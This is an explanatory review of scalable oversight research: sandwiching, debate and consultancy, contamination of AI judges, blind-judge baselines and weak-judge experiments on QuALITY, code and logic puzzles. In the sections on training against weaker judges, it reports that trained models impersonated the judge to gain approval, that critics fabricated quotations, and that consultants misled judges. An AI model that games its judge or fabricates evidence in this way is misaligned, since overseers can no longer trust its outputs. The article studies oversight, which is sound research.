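# Building real knowledge gaps between AI judges and debaters in scalable oversight experiments

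## What a sandwiching or debate experiment needs from its judge

Scalable oversight is AI safety research into how a less capable supervisor can accurately judge the work of a more capable AI. The need comes from how developers train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that earn high ratings. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns only to sound truthful. In Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that supervision gets harder as the gap in capability between the system and its overseer grows, so they plan to use AI for part of the oversight.

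To test such a method, researchers need to know the right answers so that they can score the supervisor. The supervisor must not already know them, because otherwise a good score would not show whether the method works. Researchers can usually arrange this with human supervisors, but it is much harder with a language model trained on a large part of the public internet.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a design that meets the requirement by "sandwiching" a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable. For example, people who cannot program might try to get a coding model to work as well as it does when expert software engineers guide it. The experts take no part until the end, when they grade the result. Julian Michael justifies the design in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* by arguing that if a method raises non-experts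 to expert level, that is some evidence that it would also raise experts above that level.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version of sandwiching. The non-experts could chat with the model but not retrain it, and published answer keys replaced the experts. The non-experts were ten people hired through the data-labelling company Surge AI, five for each of two multiple-choice tests with four options per question. One test was MMLU, which has exam questions from high-school to professional level, where most people lack the specialized knowledge. The other was QuALITY, which has questions about short stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read carefully. Each person answered 100 questions with the help of a chat assistant and then a different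 100 without it.

| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY, five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored higher than either the model or the people did alone. These averages cover four participants per test, because Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each. Without help, the two excluded participants had scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, above the model's best results. The researchers thought they were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading, though they could not fully rule out cheating. Excluding them makes sense, because someone who can already answer the questions is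 no test of oversight, but it makes the result depend on the researchers' decision about who knew little enough to include.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found a milder form of the same problem among the participants who stayed in. On MMLU, participants who exchanged more than one turn with the model were less likely to get the question right. That would fit a simple strategy of answering from their own knowledge when they had it and accepting the model's answer otherwise. With this strategy, a person and a model can together outscore either one alone without the person checking anything. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern does not prove that people used this strategy, but it shows how a supervisor's own knowledge can be mistaken for successful supervision.

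### How debate and consultancy work

Bowman's participants questioned the model however they liked. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, has a fixed format and adds an opponent. Suppose a lighthouse keeper called Orla burns the station's logbook in a short story, and the question is why. Answer A is that she wants to hide that she failed to light the lamp on the night of a wreck. Answer B, the correct one, is that she wants to protect her dead brother's reputation. Two debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only the question and the two answers.

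In the protocol of Michael and colleagues, the judge begins by stating how likely each answer seems, presumably about 50% each. The debaters then write opening statements at the same time, so that neither can react to the other. Debater A quotes a line in which Orla remembers the dark lamp. Debater B quotes the duty roster, which put her brother on watch. Software marks the quotations as genuine, since the judge has no other way of telling. The judge now asks whether Orla had seen the roster before she lit the fire, and adjusts the probabilities. Both debaters reply, and the rounds continue until the judge stops and settles on final probabilities. The judge's score is

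$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t,$$

where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to go on. A judge who puts 80% on B after two extensions scores about −0.42, while one who gives up at the start with 50% scores −1. Each debater's score rises with the probability the judge puts on that debater's answer. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, so that the honest side wins more often. Experiments with AI judges mostly drop the scoring and fix the number of rounds. In some, one AI proposes an answer and a second criticizes it.

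In consultancy, the judge questions a single AI, the consultant, before deciding, and there is no opponent. A coin toss determines whether the consultant argues for A or for B. A consultant assigned to A will quote the passage about the dark lamp and leave out the roster, so the judge has to think to ask who was on watch. Michael and colleagues designed this as a worst case of RLHF, where a rater faces one persuasive source and nobody contradicts it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that ordinary use has the same structure, because one person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

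Consultancy is a fairly easy protocol to beat because a coin toss decides whether the consultant argues for the right answer, so a judge who always believes the consultant will be correct only half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, and also measure how well the judge does without help. Comparing debate with that unaided baseline matters more for deciding whether debate added anything, but the judge's prior knowledge distorts this comparison.

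### Why researchers turned to AI judges

Human judging is slow. The 6,476 human judgements in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) took annotators more than a thousand hours. Kenton and colleagues used language models as judges to save time and money, and made about five million model calls across nine tasks.

Training needs even more verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the verdicts of a weaker one, polling the judge eight times for every answer and using the share of favourable votes as the reward. People cannot judge that many answers during training, so developers tend to collect human labels in advance. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that these labels fit the model less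 well as training changes it. Using a weaker model as the judge is also realistic, since a developer may well use last year's model to supervise the training of the next.

When a language model replaces the human judge, the experimenter can no longer safely assume that the judge doesn't know the material. Michael and colleagues took their stories from Project Gutenberg, an online archive of out-of-copyright books. Their human judges had evidently not read them, since in 91% of debates the judge's opening probabilities lay between 45% and 55%. But the researchers warned that the stories were probably in the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4. This did no harm while GPT-4 served as a debater, because debaters are supposed to know the story, but it would matter if such a model became the judge. This problem is called contamination, the presence of test material, or of text that gives away its answers,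 in a model's training data.

Writing new questions does not prevent an AI judge from answering correctly without the debate if the facts behind them are already in print. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used 100 new two-choice questions, based on published facts, about ten technologies that few laypeople know, including mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Before reading a debate, the human judges chose correctly only 41.3% of the time, partly because about half of them, by design, held a false belief about the topic. GPT-5.2 answered the same kind of question correctly 85% of the time without a debate, and Gemini 3 Flash 93%.

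Some researchers have a model act ignorant. In a sandwiching experiment on website design, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026, *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*) had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 play the non-expert customer and compared its behaviour with that of real users. Such role-play may be good enough for studying how customers state their wishes, but it is a poor substitute for a judge who must not know the answer, because telling a model to play a layperson does not remove what it has learned.

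### Three kinds of expertise gap

An expertise gap is any difference between debaters and judge that makes the judge depend on the debaters. The lighthouse story creates an information gap because the debaters see a text that the judge does not. There would be a knowledge gap if the question were which of two catalysts a reaction requires, and the debaters had learned the chemistry in training but the judge had not. There is a skill gap if everyone sees the same computer program but the debaters are better at finding the bug. Elasky and colleagues give an example of a large skill gap on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, where the debater (Gemini 3.1 Pro) solved 62.5% alone and the judge (Gemini 3 Flash) solved 12.5%.

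The kind of gap determines what the judge can check. With an information gap, a verified quotation is solid evidence. Khan and colleagues doubt that their results would hold without verified quotations, since a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is right. They add that knowledge a model has absorbed in training is often hard to cite or to verify with any tool, so a judge facing a knowledge gap may have little more than two confident assertions to go on. With a skill gap, the judge can in principle check every step, but whether it can do so successfully in practice is an open question.

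Real test questions often mix these kinds of gap. A weak model that fails a graduate-level physics question may lack a fact or reason badly from the facts it has, and experimenters can't tell which from its score. Contamination can close any of the gaps, including the gap in skill, because a judge that has memorized the solution to a puzzle can answer without solving it.

### Measuring what the judge gained

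Two reference points make a judge's accuracy interpretable. A blind judge gets only the question and the answer options, with no debate and no source text (some papers say "naive judge"). An informed judge gets everything, which for the lighthouse question means the whole story. The gap recovered is the share of the distance between them that a protocol closes:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{protocol accuracy} - \text{blind accuracy}}{\text{informed accuracy} - \text{blind accuracy}}$$

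The formula adapts a measure from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Collin Burns and colleagues, 2023), which studied strong models trained on weaker models' labels.

A debate experiment should measure its judge's blind accuracy, because assuming a value can overstate how much debate helps. Suppose a judge scores 50% blind, 80% after a debate and 90% when informed. Debate has recovered 30 of 40 points, or 75%. Now suppose an AI judge has already read some of the stories and scores 80% blind, 85% after debate and 90% when informed. Debate has recovered 5 of 10 points, or 50%. An experimenter who skipped the blind condition and assumed a 50% starting point because there are two options would report 35 of 40, or 87.5%. Khan and colleagues ran a blind judge to check for this contamination. Carro and colleagues get their baseline by asking each judge for an answer before the debate begins.

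Even with a blind condition, an experiment can't reliably measure the share of the gap recovered when the gap is very small. If blind accuracy is 86% and informed accuracy is 90%, then with 100 questions the standard error of the blind score alone is about 3.5 points, almost as large as the gap, so the share recovered could come out at nearly anything. Percentages recovered can also make small effects look large. The 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues reports recovering 45% of the gap between ordinary training with an AI judge (72.6% accuracy) and training on the true answers (77.3%), which was a rise of 2.1 points, to 74.7%.

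An informed judge is easy to create only when the gap is in information, because the experimenter can give the judge the missing text. When the judge instead lacks a chemistry education or coding ability, researchers have to use another ceiling, such as a stronger model's accuracy. How much of the gap is recovered then depends partly on that choice.

### Where a result might have to hold

At a minimum, a result should hold for new questions of the same sort. With the 128 questions per task that Kenton and colleagues used in 2024, an accuracy of 75% has a sampling error of about 7.5 points either way. Contamination adds an error that larger samples do not shrink, because a judge that has already read the test stories will do better on them than on new ones.

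Applying a result to a different kind of knowledge gap is riskier. In the 2024 study, judges did better with debate than unaided when the debaters had an article the judges couldn't see, but debate helped only slightly or not at all when nothing was hidden.

Much of this research is meant to help human supervisors, and results from AI judges may not carry over to them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after debate than after consultancy, whether they began with mainstream or sceptical views. Carro and colleagues tested both sorts of judge. With debate, human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% and GPT-5.2's from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Their title attributes the contrast to the type of judge, but some of it may come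 from starting accuracy, since the people had far more room to improve. When the researchers instructed the models to hold true or false beliefs, starting accuracy fell to around 50%, and still only two of the five commercial models improved significantly. But a model told to believe something false differs from a person who has never heard of the subject, so this result doesn't settle whether the type of judge explains the contrast.

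Last, a result may have to hold for debaters trained to win. Debate's theoretical guarantees apply only once training has brought the debaters to their best play against the judge, whereas most experiments simply prompt an existing model to argue. Training brings out behaviour that prompting does not. When Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems for the approval of a weaker judge, with no critic present, it began inserting remarks that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every answer. Adding a trained critic kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer, but only under a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic won nearly every time by writing at length. Against a deliberately weakened judge, the critic also made up quotations. The judge and the debaters in that study were both Gemini models with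 similar training data, so a real knowledge gap between them is unlikely.

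## Hiding the story from the judge: the QuALITY experiments

An information gap is the simplest expertise gap to create. Researchers have mostly created it with QuALITY, a set of reading comprehension questions that Bowman and colleagues also used for sandwiching. Bowman wrote in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023) that QuALITY had been the primary testbed for debate.

### The dataset and how debate experiments adapt it

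Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built *QuALITY*, a dataset of questions that people should be able to answer only after reading a long text properly. It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 texts, which average about 5,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process). Of these, 285 are stories from Project Gutenberg, mostly science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s. The rest are articles from Slate magazine and other non-fiction. The 22 freelance question writers earned a bonus for each question that turned out to be hard.

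Pang and colleagues tested each question on two groups to find out which questions were hard. Five people had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to choose an answer. Another three to five people read the whole text at their own pace, answered, and said whether the question had a single right answer and which wrong option was the most tempting. A question counts as hard if most of the skimmers got it wrong, and about half of the questions are hard by this definition. New readers with unlimited time got 97.0% of the easy questions and 89.1% of the hard ones right by majority vote.

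The original questions have four options, but a debate has two sides, so experimenters keep only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, called the best distractor. This raises the score for random guessing from 25% to 50%. Khan and colleagues found that models often concede when they have to defend an answer with little support. If the wrong side always concedes, the judge scores 100% and experimenters learn nothing about debate. A good distractor makes conceding less likely because some passages in the story usually seem to support it.

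In Khan and colleagues' experiments, debaters put tags around the words they quote from the story. A program looks for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labels the quotation verified or unverified. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations, though some AI judges believed unverified ones anyway. Because the program checks only the wording, a debater can still quote a genuine line in a misleading way, and the judge then depends on the opponent to quote the line that corrects it.

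### Judges who could skim the story

The first two debate experiments on QuALITY limited the judge's time with the story rather than hiding it. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers in at most 500 characters, supported by one to three short excerpts. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to judge each question. Depending on the condition, they saw the story alone, the story with the excerpts for both answers, or the story with both the excerpts and the arguments.

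In about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both skimmers and careful readers. On these, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments, so the excerpts helped but adding the arguments did not. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had mistrusted and ignored the arguments.

One possible reason for the failure was that neither writer had replied to the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They also used a pilot to select the better half of 32 judges, and allowed five minutes per judgement. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and the excerpts, 72.8% when they also had the opening arguments, and 72.2% when they had the counter-arguments as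 well. The differences were not statistically significant, but they showed no sign of a benefit.

This was a demanding test of debate because the judges could look things up themselves and the comparison group already had the excerpts. The experiments therefore measured only what arguments add to the excerpts.

### Hiding the whole story

Michael and colleagues hid the whole story from the judge and recruited better debaters. Their 19 participants served as both debaters and judges, and 12 of them were members of New York University's debate team. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, at most 250 of them quoted, and the average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story. The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies.

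The two experiments made different comparisons, so this result doesn't necessarily reverse the earlier one. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments plus excerpts with excerpts alone, whereas Michael and colleagues compared two debaters with one consultant. The later experiment shows that an opponent helps when the judge can't see the story. But because nobody in it judged from quotations alone, it doesn't show whether the opponent's arguments helped or only the extra evidence.

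When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage, with judges reaching 78% accuracy in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much per round as the human debaters and consultants did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It was also worse at defending wrong answers. As a consultant for the wrong answer, it deceived judges 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants. Consultancy with GPT-4 was therefore a weaker version of the worst case it is meant to represent.

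### Replacing the human judge

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) used versions of Claude 2 as both judge and debaters. Each debater wrote a single statement without seeing the other's. Reinforcement learning rewarded the debaters for convincing the judge, while the judge was trained on the correct answers to 1,586 questions. The judge's accuracy on 500 other questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% during training.

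Radhakrishnan also measured a blind judge, which scored 67.2%. The same training on correct answers left it at 67.0%, so the debate judge had not just become better at guessing from the wording of the questions. By the end of training, the debate judge scored almost 11 points higher than the blind judge. If a judge with the text would have matched the 93.5% that human readers reach on the full dataset, debate closed about 40% of the gap between a blind judge and one with the text.

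Khan and colleagues chose harder questions and a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo, which served as both debater and judge. Each debate ran for three rounds. The debater wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and another copy of the model, which could not see the story, picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. AI judges tended to favour longer arguments and answers in a certain position, so the researchers set strict word limits and had the judge decide each debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped.

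| Accuracy | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 75.6% | 88% |
| With the whole story | 92.5% | not measured |

For the AI judge, the gap recovered is

$$\frac{75.6 - 48}{92.5 - 48} = \frac{27.6}{44.5} \approx 62\%.$$

The AI judge's scores in the table come from only 47 questions, but a run with 400 questions gave a similar figure of about 60%. The calculation for the human judges has to assume how well people would score with the story. Khan and colleagues expected at least 89%. Debate recovered 97% of the gap if that ceiling is 89%, and 70% if it is 100%.

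They also varied how persuasive the debaters were, by changing the model and the number of drafts. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. These results matter for scalable oversight because a developer can train a model to persuade a judge without knowing the right answers. Radhakrishnan had seen no strong effect of persuasiveness on accuracy.

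In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested whether the pattern holds when debaters become persuasive through training. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to win debates against copies of itself. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on people's verdicts in earlier debates. On 433 hard questions, debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, but training consultants to persuade did not improve it. Averaged over the stages of training, accuracy was 77% with debate and 68% with consultancy.

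### How much the quotations contribute

Most of debate's advantage in these experiments seems to come from showing the judge both sides' evidence. Arnesen and colleagues tested this with double consultancy, in which two consultants argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, and the judge reads both. Accuracy was 75%, only two points below debate. Debate judges were also just as accurate after one round, before either side could reply, as after two. Training most visibly changed the debaters' use of evidence, as they quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before.

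Khan and colleagues got a similar result by removing the quotations and the arguments in turn. The AI judge was less accurate when it saw arguments without quotations, but more accurate with quotations alone than with both, because free argument gave the side with the wrong answer more room to mislead. Of the human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mainly on the quotations. These results agree with those of Parrish and colleagues, who found in 2022 that excerpts helped and arguments did not.

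The original case for debate gives refutation a larger role, but the QuALITY results so far provide little support for that role. This may be due more to the debaters' skill than to debate as a method. Michael and colleagues' judges used a five-point scale to rate how well debaters engaged with their opponents' arguments, and GPT-4 averaged 1.6, compared with 2.5 for human debaters.

### Why one blind judge scored 48% and another 67%

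Radhakrishnan gave a blind judge two answers to each QuALITY question, as did Khan and colleagues, but the judges' scores differed by 19 points. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of questions. Khan and colleagues used only Gutenberg stories and only hard questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly and considered clear. Radhakrishnan's training and test questions add up to 2,086, exactly the size of QuALITY's development set, one of the dataset's three parts. If the questions came from there, about half were easy and a quarter were about non-fiction. The match isn't conclusive, because Radhakrishnan's judge was told that most skimmers got the questions wrong.

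Answers are easier to guess when the question is easy or the text is non-fiction. A well-informed reader can guess what a Slate writer would say about unemployment, but has little basis for guessing about the crew of an invented spaceship. The wording of the questions also gives some answers away. Pang and colleagues trained a model to answer from only the question and the four options, and it got 43.3% right, well above the 25% expected by chance. It got 38.2% on the hard questions, which implies about 48% on the easy ones.

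The judges may also have differed in how well they guessed or how much they remembered of the stories. Chance could explain part of the difference but is unlikely to explain all of it, because a score of 48% on 47 questions has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Khan and colleagues' human blind judges scored 60%, but on only 24 different questions, so even that score could have come from pure guessing.

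### Whether the models have already read the stories

Khan and colleagues chose old science fiction because their human judges were unlikely to have read it and could not work out the answers from real-world knowledge. This choice is much less effective with an AI judge, because the stories are free to download and could be in its training data even if few people have read them.

The questions are public too. Pang and colleagues withheld the test set's answers, but both Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues took questions from the other two parts of the dataset, whose answers anyone can download. Parrish and colleagues released their writers' arguments, and Michael and colleagues released their debates as training material for other models. A model trained since then may have seen a question, its answer and a debate about it.

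In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) measured how much ordinary models know about the QuALITY texts. They asked the models 4,609 of the four-option questions, giving each text's title and author but not the text itself. Llama 3 8B got 39.5% right, GPT-3.5 44.8% and GPT-4 51.3%. With the text, GPT-3.5 reached 72.6% and GPT-4 86.1%. Yang and colleagues concluded from this large improvement that the texts were obscure enough for their purpose of teaching a model something new.

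These scores are well above 25%, but they don't establish that the models remembered the stories. The model that Pang and colleagues trained without the texts reached 43.3% from wording alone, more than Llama 3 8B and almost as much as GPT-3.5. GPT-4's extra eight points could come from memory or from better guessing. A model may also retain little of a text that appears only once or twice in its training data. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B further on the raw texts, its score fell.

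GPT-4's result also helps to explain the two blind scores. Suppose a model answers some questions reliably and picks at random on the rest. If it scores 51.3% with four options, it answers about 35% of the questions reliably and would score about 67.5% with two options. That is close to Radhakrishnan's blind score and far from the 48% that GPT-4-Turbo got on Khan and colleagues' questions. The calculation is rough, because real guesses aren't random and the best distractor is the hardest option to rule out, but it suggests that the blind scores differ more because of the questions than because of the models.

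A low blind score does not fully rule out help from memory. Khan and colleagues' blind judge saw only a question and two answers, without the story's title. A judge in a debate also reads sentences quoted from the story, which could trigger a memory that the question alone does not. For example, a model asked why Orla burned the logbook might not recognize the story from the question, but might recall the ending after reading three sentences from it. The blind condition would then miss the contamination, and researchers would wrongly credit the debate with the correct answer. Telling the blind judge the title and author, as Yang and colleagues did, would make the blind condition a stricter check.

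The blind scores of Llama 3 and GPT-4 are also a poor guide to those of judges in 2026. To teach a model the QuALITY texts, Yang and colleagues generated 455 million tokens of new text about them and put all of it online. Developers who train models on text from the internet may now include this material, so experimenters who use QuALITY with a current model need a new blind score for that model.

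### Which questions the results apply to

Khan and colleagues recommend QuALITY to other researchers after trying tasks in which nothing was hidden from the judge. In one trial, GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten benchmarks. It did worse as a judge than when answering alone on every benchmark except TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In another, debates between copies of GPT-4 did not improve the accuracy of a weaker judge, Claude 2, on exam questions. The judges could ignore the debate and rely on what they already knew. On graduate-level science questions, the debaters themselves knew too little to build a persuasive case.

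A hidden text avoids these problems. It makes the judge depend on the debaters, gives both sides material to quote, and lets researchers use the most capable model available as the judge. These are good reasons to use the task for comparing protocols. But the researchers settled on QuALITY after debate had failed on other tasks, so debate's success there is little evidence of how often it would help on tasks chosen for different reasons.

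The results should carry over best to questions that a few passages in a long document can settle. Suppose an AI system has read two million of a company's emails and the question is whether two managers agreed to fix prices. The supervisor has no time to read the emails, but one debater can quote the message that looks like an agreement and the other can quote the reply that turned it down. Software can confirm that both messages exist. As in the QuALITY debates, the debaters have to find the decisive passage and show it to someone who hasn't read the rest.

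Even with short stories, quotations sometimes can't show a judge which answer is right. Khan and colleagues examined the debates in which human judges chose the wrong answer. In 67% of them, the debater arguing for the right answer picked poor quotations, a mistake that better debaters might avoid. But in 26% the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it depended on large inferences beyond the text. These figures overlap because an error could have several causes.

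Khan and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work when the evidence is spread over a whole scientific literature, as it may be outside fiction. They suggest that other fields will need other kinds of checkable evidence, such as simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics. Their doubt about knowledge absorbed in training is harder to resolve with a tool. In the catalyst example, a debater may know the answer from thousands of scattered cases, none of which states it. Even if the debater finds a relevant sentence in a textbook, the judge needs some chemistry to tell whether it applies to this reaction.

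Bowman's plans ran into the same difficulty. Bowman wanted debaters to present evidence that the judge could check, but also wanted questions harder than QuALITY's, so that even careful judges with internet access would need the debaters. Bowman next proposed using GPQA, a set of science questions written by specialists with PhD-level training. Many of those questions depend on working knowledge that scientists rarely write down, so debaters have little to quote.

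## Using a weaker model as judge and hiding nothing

An experimenter can also show the judge everything and create a skill gap by using a stronger model for the debaters than for the judge. Stronger models tend to know more, so this usually creates some knowledge gap too. The design suits mathematics, programming and logic, where there is no text to hide. Its weakness is that the judge can ignore the debate and work out the answer itself.

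### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden text

Kenton and colleagues tried this design in 2024 because they wanted the gap between judge and debaters to come from several abilities. They thought a hidden text was too narrow a stand-in for superhuman ability. A judge in a QuALITY debate lacks only the story, but people overseeing a superhuman system may have every relevant document and still lag behind it in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge.

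They used nine sets of two-option questions. In three sets, including QuALITY, the debaters saw an article that the judge did not. Five sets hid nothing from the judge and covered exam questions, graduate-level science, common misconceptions, school mathematics and formal logic. The ninth used images that both the debaters and the judge could see. The debaters were Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Gemma 7B.

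When an article was hidden from the judge, every judge except Gemma 7B did better after a debate than unaided. On the five text-only sets with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 did better with a debate (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and both Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, did worse. One positive result with that p-value among four judges is weak evidence that debate helped.

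Kenton and colleagues gave little weight to the results from the weakest and strongest judges. They thought Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had no disadvantage relative to the debaters. They also suspected that models judge debates poorly because developers train them mainly to answer questions directly.

In a variant, the AI chose which answer to defend. A lone consultant persuaded the judge about as often when its answer was wrong as when it was right. When the AI faced an opponent, the judge rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

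### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues went further by letting both sides choose their positions. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, writes and defends a solution. Another copy, the critic, decides whether to agree. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. This is a fairer baseline than consultancy in which a coin toss decides the answer, because the proposer always defends its own solution.

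The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and the 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the public evaluation set. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which penalizes a judge for favouring one verdict. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect",

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where *TP* is the number of times the judge gave that verdict rightly, *FP* the number of times it gave it wrongly, and *FN* the number of times it should have given it but did not. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%, because it never identifies an incorrect solution.

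| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge did its own checking (without critic, with critic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
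| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points, the lower end of the 7-to-16-point range. In the three pairs where debate helped, most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions.

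The critic helped in the three pairs where it could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could from the problem and solution alone. In the two pairs that showed no benefit, it had almost no such advantage. Where the critic helped, the judge's score after seeing the critique came within three points of the critic's own. The difference in solving ability did not predict which pairs benefited. Qwen3.5-35B solved 13 points more than its judge, Qwen3-4B, but its critiques made no difference, while Qwen3.5-122B led its judge by less than nine points and its critiques helped.

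The judge also has to check the critic's claims. The last column of the table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge itself worked through the problem. With a critic present, gpt-oss-20B mostly stopped doing so and summarized the critic's view instead.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe one case where a critic helped the judge and one where it didn't. In the first, the problem asks for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only sums below *n*. Without a critic, the judge ran through the supplied examples and accepted the program. With a critic, the judge worked through the case *n* = 3, *s* = 3, where the minimum is 5, and rejected the program. In the second case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed at *n* = 0. The judge,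 gpt-oss-20B, dismissed the objection after writing a table of checks that included a special rule for *n* = 0 that the program did not contain.

These examples make the explanation plausible, but there are only five pairs. Both requirements failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether either one would be enough. The successful pairs also contained the most capable models. A developer needs questions with known answers to test whether the critic beats the judge, but debate is meant for questions without them.

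### Training against a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with a good solution and gained nothing by attacking it. In the 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues, the critic's reward was the share of the judge's votes that went against the solution. Early in training, this critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions. If a critic almost always objects, the judge learns little from the objection alone and has to assess the argument.

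One model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned to write both solutions and critiques. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which stayed unchanged. To check that the judge was weaker, the researchers had it solve the same competition-style mathematics problems. It solved 65.6% of the training problems and 66.7% of the held-out problems correctly. The model in training started slightly below this level but soon passed it, so the judge became the weaker model only during training.

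The gap was also modest. At their peaks, the trained models were about 8 points ahead of the judge with debate (74.7%), about 6 without a critic (72.6%) and about 11 with the true answers as reward (77.3%). The pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested on logic puzzles had gaps of 32 and 50 points.

Accuracy held up after the peak with debate but fell without a critic. This is the more useful result, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training. Without a critic, the judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training.

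Kenton and colleagues then widened the gap by turning off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, which left the judge with the same knowledge but much less room to use it. Its verdicts became less reliable, but when the solver could answer the critique, the solver's accuracy recovered almost to the level it had reached with the normal judge and a single critique. This extra turn made no difference with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues also found that rebuttals made no difference, but their debaters had not been trained to debate.

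In another experiment relevant to the two requirements that Elasky and colleagues proposed, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train a critic to classify solutions, and it learned to do so accurately. When they instead rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly. A critic can therefore have more knowledge than the judge and still fail to convey it.

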